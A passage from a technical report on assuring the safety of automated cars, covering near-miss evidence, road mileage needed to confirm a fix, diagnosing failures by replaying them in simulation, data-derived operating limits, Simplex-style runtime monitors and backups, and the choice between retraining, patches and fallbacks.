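Koopman and Wagner therefore want developers to investigate every incident, including near misses. If there are 50 near misses for every hazardous event, the 100 cars would provide 2,000 near misses a year to investigate. This works only if near misses have the same causes as crashes and the cars record them. A car may fail to detect many pedestrians who pass unharmed, and record none of these failures, before it hits one.

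Koopman and Wagner insist that the evidence must already support an expectation of acceptable safety before the first deployment, even if it is a pilot with limited exposure. They also insist that developers must not lower their initial standards on the assumption that later updates will fix the bugs. Whether a company follows these rules depends on its safety culture, which outsiders can hardly check.

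### How many miles confirm a fix

Suppose a fault used to occur about once in 10 million miles, and the developer wants to show that a fix has reduced that rate. If recurrences are independent, then by the rule of three the developer needs 30 million miles without one for 95% confidence, which takes 15 weeks at 2 million miles a week. If the fault recurs once, the required distance rises to about 47 million miles, or almost 24 weeks.

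Four weeks without a recurrence is weak evidence that the fix worked. The fleet drives 8 million miles in that time, and even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 45% chance that the fault wouldn't recur.

The calculation assumes that the cars record every recurrence. If the triggers catch only half of them, the fleet needs 60 million miles without a recorded recurrence, which takes 30 weeks. The miles must also cover the usual mix of conditions. If the fault appears only on snow, 30 million miles without a recurrence between May and August do not test the fix.

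A software update during the count changes the system being tested. Koopman and Wagner list such changes as a threat to the validity of road testing, and they consider it unaffordable to repeat full-scale road testing before each periodic update. If the developer updates the software every six weeks and restarts the count each time, no version drives more than 12 million miles. That distance can only support a claim of less than one recurrence in 4 million miles, so the developer never reaches the target.

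Some of the old miles may still count if the developer can limit what the update changed. Suppose the fleet has driven 18 million clean miles when the update arrives, and an analysis of the software shows that the update can at most have doubled the fault's rate. If the new rate is λ per mile, the old one was at least λ/2, and the probability of a clean record over M_old miles with the old version and M_new miles with the new one is at most

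e^(−λ(M_old/2 + M_new)).

Each old mile counts for half, so the 18 million old miles count as 9 million, and the fleet needs 21 million more instead of 30 million. But the factor of two comes from the analysis and can't be confirmed from the miles. A developer may be able to justify such a limit for a small correction to a map. This is much harder after retraining, which can change the detector's output on any image.

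After a software update, old recordings remain more useful than old mileage. The developer can run the new detector on the stored camera images and check whether it finds the people that the old one missed. Data on how fast people cross or how often other cars cut in also remain useful, as long as the update doesn't change the car's driving so much that other road users react to it differently.

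## Correcting the simulation and widening its constraints

A recorded anomaly may mean that the car has a fault the simulation could have exposed, that the simulator differs from the road, or that the car met conditions nobody simulated. The developer can narrow down the cause by comparing the recorded conditions with the input constraints and replaying the recording in the simulator.

### Diagnosis by replay

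| Recorded conditions | Replay in simulation | Likely explanation | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the constraints | The car fails again | The search never tried this scenario | The choice of scenarios, and the car |
| Inside the constraints | The car copes | The simulator differs from the road | The simulator |
| Outside the constraints, inside the ODD | Either | The constraints were too narrow | The simulated range |
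| Outside the ODD | Either | The car left its permitted conditions | The check that should have ended the automated drive |
| Unusual in a way that no parameter describes | Often the car copes | The simulation lacks something that mattered | The list of parameters |

Suppose a person crosses at 1.9 m/s in 9 mm of rain per hour, just inside the simulation's limits of 2 m/s and 10 mm, and the car stops too late. (Figures in this section without a source are invented.) If the simulated car also stops too late, the simulator represents the danger correctly, but the search never tried this combination. The developer should then vary the speed, rain and distance around the recorded values to find out how large the dangerous region is. If the simulated car stops in time, the developer must find out what the simulator gets wrong.

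If the rain had reached 14 mm per hour, the diagnosis would depend on the ODD. The simulation was too narrow if the ODD allows that much rain, but if the ODD ends at 12 mm per hour, the car should not have been driving normally, and the fault lies in whatever should have detected the rain.

Sometimes the record isn't enough to tell whether a constraint held. If the record lists the road's grip as unknown, the developer can replay the event with maximum decelerations from 4 to 8 m/s². If the simulated car fails only when the maximum is below 6 m/s², a slippery road would explain the event, although other errors might too.

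One replay is not enough to decide whether a failure recurs. Like the golf cart's simulator, several common simulators do not repeat a test exactly (*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, 2026). The driving software can also vary between runs. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, were not completely reproducible with identical inputs, and that Apollo itself was one of the main reasons. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found inconsistent results in 1% to 5% of its simulated tests and discarded them, but a developer investigating a real event can't do that. If a failure recurs in 30% of replays, a single replay misses it 70% of the time, but ten independent replays all miss it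 less than 3% of the time.

Reproducing a failure in simulation can also mislead, because the simulated car may fail for a different reason. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which concerns software agents rather than vehicles, describes a replay that stops as soon as a request departs from the recorded sequence. A car developer can similarly compare the simulated detections, predicted paths and brake commands with the recorded ones. If the real car braked late because it detected a person late, but the simulated car braked late because it predicted that the person would stop, the replay has exposed a second fault without explaining the first.

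### Traffic that follows the record and traffic that reacts

In the simplest kind of replay, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. *DriveMLP* (2026) calls this a non-reactive simulation and uses it to train a driving program. This kind of replay suits the initial diagnosis, in which the simulated car should do what the real one did, but it becomes misleading once the developer tests a correction. If the corrected car brakes a second earlier, the car behind still follows its recorded path and runs into it, although an attentive driver would have braked.

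*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests simulated traffic on cases where the automated car departs from the recording in a way that would cause a collision or near miss if everyone else kept to the record, but that other road users could resolve by reacting reasonably. *ReactDrive* (2026) generates videos in which they do react, and human judges preferred its reactions to those of competing models. However, a plausible reaction isn't necessarily what the person in the recording would have done. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that each real episode has only one outcome, so nobody can observe the alternative. Its benchmark uses the simulator CARLA, which can run the same event again with a different path for the car, but this tests one model of traffic against another rather than against people.

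At least one carmaker already replays failures in generated video. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company XPeng, describes a model that generates images for seven cameras while the driving software steers. Each replay begins with a recorded segment from before the event, to give the software time to perceive and respond. Reviewers compared the new version of the model with an earlier one on the same cases. The new version reproduced the failure more faithfully in 19% of them, about as faithfully in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%. The report states that these figures are not an absolute success rate, and two versions that both reproduce a failure badly would also count as comparable. The model can also lose parts of a scene that stay hidden for a long time, which is a serious weakness for events that begin behind a parked van.

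Generated scenes can contain errors, such as a pedestrian who appears from nowhere. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore separates valid failures from duplicates, invalid scenarios and artefacts before counting them as evidence. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* treats a failure as invalid if it occurs only in particular simulators. That rule suits failures found by a search, but it would be wrong for failures recorded on the road, which are real even if no simulator reproduces them.

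### Finding the error in the simulator

The developer can locate an error by replacing parts of the simulation with recorded data, one at a time. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components that can each be simulated or real: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation (the estimate of the car's own position), actuation (steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics), and the control computer with its software. If the detector misses a person in the recorded images but finds the same person in the simulated ones, the images differ in a way that affects detection. If it finds the person equally early in both, but the real car needed 3 metres more than the simulated one to stop, the error is probably in the brakes, the tyres or the road surface.

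*RAPT* (2026) tested automated diagnosis on 16 recorded failures of humanoid robots. Narrowing a failure down to a subsystem helped the researchers find unnoticed mismatches between simulation and reality, such as different controller settings.

Correcting a value to match one recording is risky. Suppose a car braked at 5 m/s² on a wet road where the simulator assumed 8. Changing the 8 to a 5 would reproduce the event, but other wet roads may allow 4 or 7. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) describes this problem in models of how drivers follow the car ahead, where single fitted values can reproduce average traffic and still give overconfident results in new situations. Bayesian calibration instead produces a probability distribution over plausible values, from which the developer can draw many values to simulate each wet crossing.

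The corrected simulator also has to match more than the event that prompted the correction. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the rates of near misses in thousands of real and simulated scenarios. In their worked example, a simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. After an improvement, it produces 58 and meets an accuracy criterion set in advance. The developer should also compare the rates for each type of road user, because too few simulated near misses with cyclists could offset too many with cars in the overall rate.

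### New ranges, object types and parameters

When a recording lies outside the constraints, the developer extends the range and estimates how often the new values occur. This estimate has to come from ordinary driving rather than from triggered recordings. If one crossing in 5,000 involves a fast scooter and the car fails in 20% of these cases, fast scooters add 0.004 percentage points to the failure rate per crossing. Among the triggered recordings, fast scooters might account for one crossing in 50, and an estimate based on those recordings would be 100 times too high.

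Object types also need a rule for whatever the list omits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) distinguishes permissive attributes, which include unlisted instances, from restrictive ones, which include only listed instances. A permissive "tractor" covers tractors of every shape, size and colour, while a restrictive one might cover only green tractors. If "person crossing" is permissive, a unicyclist lies inside the constraints, and the developer has claimed results for someone who never appeared in the simulation. Making it restrictive excludes the unicyclist, which is more honest, but the car then needs a monitor that can recognise what isn't on the list.

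Some anomalies require adding a parameter to the simulation. Suppose a person crosses at 1.4 m/s in dry weather, carrying a sheet of plasterboard that hides everything but their feet, and the detector misses them. The crossing meets every stated constraint, but the simulator has no parameter for carried objects, so it draws an ordinary pedestrian and the simulated car stops. The developer might look for an error in the simulator's physics, but the recorded images show that the plasterboard hid the person. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* likewise noted that simplified models may omit objects that become important in real operation.

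The developer then adds a parameter such as "carried object", with the values "none", "small" and "large" and a frequency for each. All earlier simulations count as "none", so a failure bound derived from them doesn't cover people who carry large objects. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) requires a formal language for operating limits to allow such changes to its categories and to support automatic checks that a scenario stays within the limits. These checks need measurable definitions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), for example, heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm per hour.

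### Environment models learned from logs

Instead of adjusting parameters by hand, engineers can train a model on recordings of how the surroundings respond to the vehicle. Shin, Shin and Bae (2022), in *Environment Imitation*, adapted imitation learning, which usually trains a program to copy an expert's decisions. They put the real environment in the place of the expert. If s_t is the sensor measurement at time t and a_t the vehicle's action, the learned model δ predicts the next measurement from the last l pairs:

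s_(t+1) = δ((s_(t−l+1), a_(t−l+1)), …, (s_t, a_t)).

The vehicle's controller chooses each action from the model's prediction, so a small error can affect the next action and grow from step to step. The simplest training method, behaviour cloning, compares each prediction with the recorded measurement. A second method also trains another network to tell simulated behaviour from recorded behaviour, and rewards the model for predictions that this network classifies as recorded. This method runs the model together with the controller during training, so the model also learns from the consequences of its own errors.

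Shin and colleagues tested both methods and a combination of them on a LEGO robot that followed the border between black and white paper. Each log lasted one second and contained 25 pairs of brightness measurements and steering angles. To score a model, they calculated eight measures of how smoothly the robot drove, scaled each from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average difference between real and simulated runs from 1. The combined method scored 98.7% with three logs and 99.3% with 30. High scores are easy to get on this scale, since a model that changed the brightness at random still scored 82.5%. Simulations ten times as long showed no problem with accumulating errors.

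A developer would mainly want such a model to test software that has never driven a vehicle. Shin and colleagues trained one on controllers that turned by 10, 30 or 50 degrees and used it to test controllers that turned by 20 or 40. It scored above 96%, but both new angles lay between angles in the training data. A model trained on people who cross at up to 2.5 m/s would have to extrapolate to a scooter at 6 m/s.

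The method also assumes that no third party interferes between the vehicle and its surroundings, which doesn't fit a street where people react to one another. Like the compact descriptions of customers' drives, the model can't include a pedestrian the sensors missed.

### Operating limits derived from data

The simplest way to derive a limit of normal behaviour from data is to take the largest recorded value. *Synchronization between Run-Time and Design-Time View of Context-Aware Automotive System Architectures* (Obergfell, Segler and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to the driver's window of a BMW. In eight months of driving, nobody had the window open above 102.7 km/h, so this became the limit. The researchers then deliberately opened the window at higher speeds. Their software detected the anomalies, and an import function automatically updated the engineers' design model. All this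 took place in the laboratory with recorded data, and engineers still had to judge whether the anomaly was dangerous.

Some of the learned conditions reflected the circumstances of the test. The drivers parked in an underground garage and had to open the window to reach a card reader, so the software associated an open window with poor satellite reception. Another condition involved a debugging message.

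Separate limits also don't restrict combinations of values. Suppose a fleet has driven at up to 100 km/h in dry weather and up to 40 km/h in heavy rain. Separate limits on speed and rain would allow 100 km/h in heavy rain. A convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the recorded points, would exclude that combination but still allow 70 km/h in moderate rain, even if no car had driven at that speed in such rain.

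Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method that follows the recorded points more closely. Each recorded point xᵢ has an affinity function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ controls how far the function reaches, and the method makes it larger where recorded points lie close together. The overall affinity of a condition x is

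α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two recorded points each contribute 0.6, the overall affinity is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the limits if its affinity reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold so that it should exclude no more than a chosen share of new recordings from the same source. Engineers can also supply points that must stay outside the limits. The method then shrinks the functions that contribute most at those points until the affinity there is low enough.

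Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true limits they knew. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside those limits, compared with 79% and 74% of all the test conditions. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of new recordings, the method accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the limits for one component and 46% for the other, because the data didn't cover large parts of the permitted range. When the researchers left a region out of the data in another test, a convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when they also supplied points from the region as exclusions.

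Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a developer adds recordings of fast scooters that the car nearly hit, the region grows to include them, although the car can't yet handle them. The EPIcuRus tool avoids this problem because it learns its conditions from tests labelled as passes or failures. A region derived from traffic helps developers decide what to simulate, and the simulation then has to show where in that region the car is safe.

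### A parking system that missed animals

Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, connected many steps of the assurance loop in one simulated automated valet parking system. Their employer, the car-parts supplier DENSO, led the system's development as a test case. Its operational design domain (ODD) limits the car to 2.8 m/s and excludes snow and ice on the driving lanes. The safety goal is to avoid collisions with pedestrians while the car is moving.

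The object detector learned from synthetic images that contained no animals. A separate monitor estimates depth and motion from the camera images, checks whether they match the detector's output, and converts the result into a risk level. When Esen and Liao placed unknown objects such as animals in the simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise them. The monitor raised the risk level and passed it to a "safety shield", a program that stopped the car.

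| Step | Status in the account by Esen and Liao |
|---|---|
| Exposing the missed animals, raising the risk level and stopping the car | Carried out in simulation |
| Collecting images of animals and retraining the detector | Proposed |
| Detecting animals with the retrained component | Expected of the next version |
| Updating requirements and the ODD from simulation traces | Described as part of the loop, without an example of a changed limit |

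Esen and Liao give no figures for how often the monitor detected animals or raised false alarms. False alarms matter less in a car park than on a street, because a car travelling at 2.8 m/s can brake to a stop at 7 m/s² in less than 0.6 metres, usually without endangering anyone.

Retraining alone would leave a gap in the specification. The published requirement for the detector covers only pedestrians, so a detector that missed every animal would still meet it. The developer would also have to add animals to the requirement and to the simulated object types. Otherwise, a later update could undo the improvement without failing a test.

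### A scooter at 6 m/s

Another scooter example, with different figures, shows how a wider constraint can lead to a new speed limit. A car travels at v = 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), reacts in t = 0.5 seconds and brakes at a = 7 m/s². A scooter rider becomes visible d = 8 metres to the side of the car's path and crosses at speed u. The rider may stop or fall in the lane, so the car can't count on passing behind them. It must either stop before the crossing point or pass it before the rider arrives. The calculation ignores the size of both vehicles.

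The car needs vt + v²/(2a) = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres to stop. If it is closer than that when the person appears, it has to pass first. The hardest case is a distance just under 20.7 metres, which the car covers in 1.49 seconds without braking. It therefore always has a safe option if

t + v/(2a) ≤ d/u,

which gives u ≤ 8/1.49, or about 5.4 m/s.

The simulation covered crossing speeds up to 2.5 m/s, and the car passed every test. Then a car in the field records a scooter at 6 m/s, which reaches the car's path in 1.33 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car can pass before the scooter from up to 18.5 metres away and can stop from 20.7 metres or more. Between these distances it can do neither, and if it brakes from just beyond 18.5 metres, it is still moving at about 20 km/h when it reaches the crossing point, after the scooter has arrived.

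The car covers this 2.2-metre gap in 0.16 seconds. A small timing error could therefore move the simulated car out of the gap and prevent the failure from recurring, so the developer has to vary the timing in the replays as well.

The recorded speed lies outside the constraint of 2.5 m/s, so the developer widens the simulation and looks for a speed at which the gap disappears:

v ≤ 2a(d/u − t) = 14 × (1.333 − 0.5) = 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h.

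This cap is safe only if the detector recognises a scooter rider as quickly as a pedestrian. If the widened simulation shows that detection takes 0.3 seconds longer, the reaction time rises to 0.8 seconds and the cap falls to about 27 km/h. Each additional tenth of a second lowers the cap by about 5 km/h.

| Crossing speed | Highest safe speed with a reaction time of 0.5 s | With 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
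| 2.5 m/s | 136 km/h | 121 km/h |
| 5 m/s | 55 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 6 m/s | 42 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 7 m/s | 32 km/h | 17 km/h |

The original tests were so undemanding that a detection delay of 0.3 seconds would not have changed their results at 50 km/h, as the first row shows.

The caps also depend on the car choosing correctly whether to brake. If it can no longer stop but brakes anyway, it may reach the crossing point just after the scooter. The caps don't prevent a rider from hitting the side of the car either, because a 4.5-metre car may still be crossing the rider's path after its front has passed. No speed cap rules this out for a rider at 6 m/s who doesn't brake, so the developer still needs a fuller simulation that includes the vehicles' dimensions.

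### One event is not a range, and a range is not a permit

Extending the simulation to exactly 6 m/s would fit it to a single rider. The next rider may travel at 7 m/s, for which a cap of 42 km/h is too high. But allowing for every conceivable speed would leave the vehicle barely able to move, since someone crossing at 15 m/s would require a cap of less than 2 km/h. The developer needs measured speeds from many scooters to choose a sensible range, and has to state which speeds fall outside it.

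With several recordings, the developer can also check the correction. For example, if there are 20 recordings of fast crossings, the developer can use 15 to adjust the simulation and test whether it reproduces the other five. If there is only one, the simulation may reproduce the event only because it was adjusted to match it.

Widening the simulation also leaves the ODD unchanged. If the developer wants permission to operate the car in new conditions, such as heavier rain or another city, it needs evidence that the car is safe in those conditions. Clean runs in the old conditions may add little to that evidence.

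Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much such runs contribute when a car moves from winter to summer driving. They describe operating conditions as probability distributions rather than sets, because the same scenarios may occur in both seasons with different frequencies. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A developer who moves from dry roads to heavy rain has no good reason to assume that the new conditions are no worse, so the old runs would replace even fewer new ones.

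## Choosing between retraining, a patch and a fallback

Reproducing an anomaly in simulation does not fix the fault in the car. During a drive, the car's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to keep the learned component in control. The developer has days or weeks to decide how to change the fleet, and can use recordings, simulations and tests. Either decision can lead to a fallback. The software may hand control of a single car to a backup, or the developer may withdraw every car from certain roads.

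### Switching while the backup can still help

Most designs for the car's own decision derive from the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified controller with a monitor and a simple, safe backup, like the runtime assurance for aircraft described earlier. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers and update control software in a running system. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

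The monitor has to switch to the backup before the danger is acute. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. The unverified controller may act for one more control period only if the vehicle will still be in R when that period ends. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 40 km/h, the backup brakes at 8 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. (Figures in this section without a source are invented.) Braking takes 7.7 metres. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check, the car travels 1.1 metres and then needs 8.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup if the obstacle is less than about 9.3 metres away. If it switches with only 5 metres left, the car hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h despite full braking.

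A monitor can also intervene without switching. Zheng and colleagues describe "shielding", which rejects or modifies individual commands but otherwise leaves the learned controller in control. They suggest shielding for local violations and switching for more serious ones, such as a failed assumption.

### Tests on a one-tenth-scale car

Musau and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a one-tenth-scale car. Four learned controllers took turns steering it, using camera images or lidar readings. Twenty times a second, the software calculated every position the car could reach within the next second if it kept its current command. It represented these positions as a chain of boxes slightly larger than the true set, so the check could raise false alarms but could not miss a collision predicted by the model of the car. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, a simple program that steers towards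 gaps took over. The learned controller regained control after 1.25 seconds of safe commands.

The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs (6.5%). Fifty-three of these crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the two controllers that imitated recorded driving. Looking more than one second ahead eliminated these crashes in later runs.

The real model car completed 80 runs without a collision, but on a track without obstacles and at no more than 1 m/s. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the check kept predicting collisions with the walls, and the learned controllers drove only about 9% to 26% of the time. The lack of collisions is therefore mainly evidence about the backup. In simulation, one learned controller drove 99% of the time at 0.5 m/s without obstacles, but only 33% at 1.5 m/s with them.

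Musau and colleagues had not verified the backup, so the car could still enter a state from which no controller could avoid a crash. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid having to verify the backup in advance by checking each of its plans during operation:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup extends the command into a plan that ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain, such as standing at the roadside.
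3. A checker predicts the vehicle's motion under the whole plan. If the vehicle stays safe throughout, the checker stores the plan and the vehicle executes the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the vehicle executes the next command of the last stored plan.

If the vehicle starts with a safe plan and the checker accepts only safe plans, the vehicle stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof is by induction, since the checker only replaces one safe plan with another. In a simulation where neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle, two collided without this check, while all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

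Like the proofs discussed earlier, this one depends on an accurate model. On a street, the checker also needs input constraints, such as a maximum crossing speed.

### Backups for perception

The checker also needs the positions of the obstacles. In the model-car simulations, the software had the cones' positions in advance, but on a street a car gets obstacle positions from its detector.

An aircraft on a taxiway is an easier case because it has several ways to measure its position. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration on a taxiing aircraft with a neural network that does the same job as TaxiNet. The engineers deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from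 satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The software used the monitor with the highest confidence and commanded the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer shows the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe but gives no success rates. He also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

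For cars, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design that adds a conventional lidar detector to the learned one. Engineers can prove that the lidar detector finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it is certain to detect a half-metre-high object up to 30 metres away. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can then travel at up to 62 km/h and still stop in time if the object is stationary. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is, so it doesn't help predict that a person is about to cross.

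The earlier design could only respond with a full stop, which Bansal and colleagues consider too cautious. In their version, the safety layer sends the violated constraint to the learned layer and requests another action. The car carries out the new action if it passes the check; otherwise, the safety layer overrides it. They prove that this preserves safety, provided that the check is sound, a safe action always exists, and the safety layer operates within its stated limits.

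The safety layer may also use the learned lane detector, although such layers are normally not allowed to do so. Bansal and colleagues treat the lane detector as independent of the obstacle detector because neither uses the other's output. This is weaker than statistical independence, since one damaged sensor could cause errors in both.

Having several backup controllers can also reduce unnecessary interventions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combine backup controllers for mobile robots and choose between them according to the situation. This enlarges the set of recoverable states, so the unverified controller can run longer before a backup takes over. They report that the system remained safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving.

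An intervention that keeps the car safe can still prevent it from reaching its destination, for example if a detour to avoid a collision leaves it with too little charge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work concentrates on local safety, such as avoiding collisions, rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

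### Updating a risk estimate during the drive

A car can estimate how dangerous its present situation is instead of making a yes-or-no check. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this with a bow-tie diagram, which traces how threats lead to a hazardous event and then to a consequence. Barriers before or after the event may interrupt the sequence. In the car example, the threats are a crossing pedestrian and another vehicle in the path. The learned controller is the first barrier. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and radar-based emergency braking is the last barrier.

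The estimated collision rate in a state s is

R(collision | s) = [R(T₁ | s) F₁(s) + R(T₂ | s) F₂(s)] F₃(s),

where R(T | s) is how often a threat occurs, F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that the learned controller fails to handle it, and F₃ is the probability that emergency braking fails. The state includes the weather, known faults and the monitors' outputs. Suppose threats occur once a minute in total. In clear weather the controller fails in 10% of cases and the braking in 20%, so the estimate is 0.02 collisions per minute. With a blurred camera in heavy rain, the probabilities might rise to 40% and 60%, and the estimate to 0.24, twelve times as high.

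Hartsell and colleagues derived the failure probabilities from simulations, then compared the estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated scenes. The estimates fitted those collisions better than a constant rate did, even though the researchers calculated the constant from the same data. But the system overestimated high risks. On the fitted lines, an estimate of one collision per minute corresponded to about one actual collision per minute, and an estimate of three to about 1.8. The prototype car averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rare failures of a car fit for the road.

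The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors increased the total processing time from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds. The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently within a given state. A parked van that hides a pedestrian from both camera and radar breaks this assumption unless the state includes the van. Hartsell and colleagues did not use the estimate to switch controllers, and left that to future work.

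### What the developer should weigh

The developer can start from five questions. In the table, "exposure" means how often the fleet encounters the hazard and in how many kinds of situation.

| Question | Favours a fallback | Favours a patch | Favours retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Death or serious injury is possible and no tested fix exists | Any severity, if the fix is well understood | Limited harm, or a fallback already controls the risk |
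| What is the exposure? | Conditions that the car can recognise and avoid | A narrow situation that a rule can describe | Many situations with no simple description |
| Is the cause known? | No, or only roughly | Yes, and a rule or map can compensate for it | Yes, and it lies in the learned component |
| What data are available? | One recording may be enough | Enough to replay and vary the event | Many varied examples, with some kept back for testing |
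| How long does verification take? | Hours or days for a simple restriction | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |

The answers may support different options, and a developer can use several in sequence. If a detector sometimes misses people in heavy rain, the developer can stop running the cars in heavy rain at once, lower their speed in moderate rain a week later, and retrain the detector over the following months. The next section covers what Waymo chose in its recalls.

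A fallback reduces the service without fixing the fault, and it can create new hazards. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, a fault causes one hazardous event per million miles, and retraining takes ten weeks. The fault would cause 20 hazardous events in that time. Withdrawing the cars from the affected roads might prevent 18 of them. Suppose that making the cars stop at every alarm from a monitor would also prevent 18, but would result in 1,000 stops a week. If one stop in 500 causes a rear-end collision, this fallback would cause 20 collisions over the ten weeks and do more harm than good.

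The hardware a car needs also depends on its fallback. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish a car that must keep driving in a restricted mode after a fault from one that only has to reach a safe stop. The car that keeps driving may need more working sensors and computers. They also cite research showing that when and how a car stops affects safety. Their case study uses a synthetic vehicle, so it doesn't establish which hardware a real car needs.

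A patch can miss related cases. A rule that slows the car beside parked vans would prevent the scooter conflict there, but not beside a hedge or a skip. If 60% of the dangerous crossings begin behind vans, the rule does not address the other 40%, and the recordings may contain none of them. A broader rule, such as slowing down wherever the car cannot see 8 metres to the side, covers more cases but makes many journeys slower.

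### Regressions after retraining

Retraining can cover cases that nobody knows how to describe in a rule, but it can also change outputs that were correct. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classification, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide such cases. Suppose the old detector is right on 9,500 of 10,000 images, and the new one corrects 250 of the errors but makes 150 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, yet the 150 new errors may include most of the images of children on scooters. According to the study, negative flips are most likely when developers add categories, as they might after finding that a detector misses animals.

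*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger regression in a complete driving program. A learned perception component turns camera and lidar data into a list of internal numbers, and a learned policy turns those numbers into driving commands. The researchers retrained the perception component with the same design and data but a new random start, and left the policy unchanged. The two versions scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of how well the component maps the scene, 0.586 and 0.593 out of 1. But the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. On average, the car completed only 54% of its route.

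The new component apparently kept the information but arranged it differently, so the policy misread it. When Li and colleagues connected the new component to the old component's decoder, which converts the internal numbers into a map, the mapping score dropped to 0.203. They then compared several ways to restore the driving score, including an adapter, a small layer between the new component and the policy that translates the new numbers into the old arrangement.

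| Change to the perception component | Policy unchanged | Policy retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Linear adapter | Convolutional adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different sensor arrangement | 15.3 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Training on real instead of simulated images | 34.8 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

After the sensor change, retraining the policy and its related parts took 22 hours, compared with less than one hour for the convolutional adapter. But the adapter didn't fully restore the score, and the average does not show which situations remained worse. The adapter is also another learned component that the developer has to test.

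The result comes from one driving program and one simulated manoeuvre, a right turn at a junction without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. Retraining from a new random start is also a drastic update. Continuing to train the existing network would probably change the internal numbers less, but Li and colleagues did not test this. If the detector passes on a list of objects and positions instead of internal numbers, this mismatch cannot arise, though the new detector may still make different errors.

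### Which tests to repeat

| Test | After retraining | After a patch | After adding a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded event, with variations | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat, including the moment of the switch |
| Scenarios that the car passed before | All | Those the change can affect, plus a random sample of the rest | Those in which the fallback can be triggered, plus a random sample |
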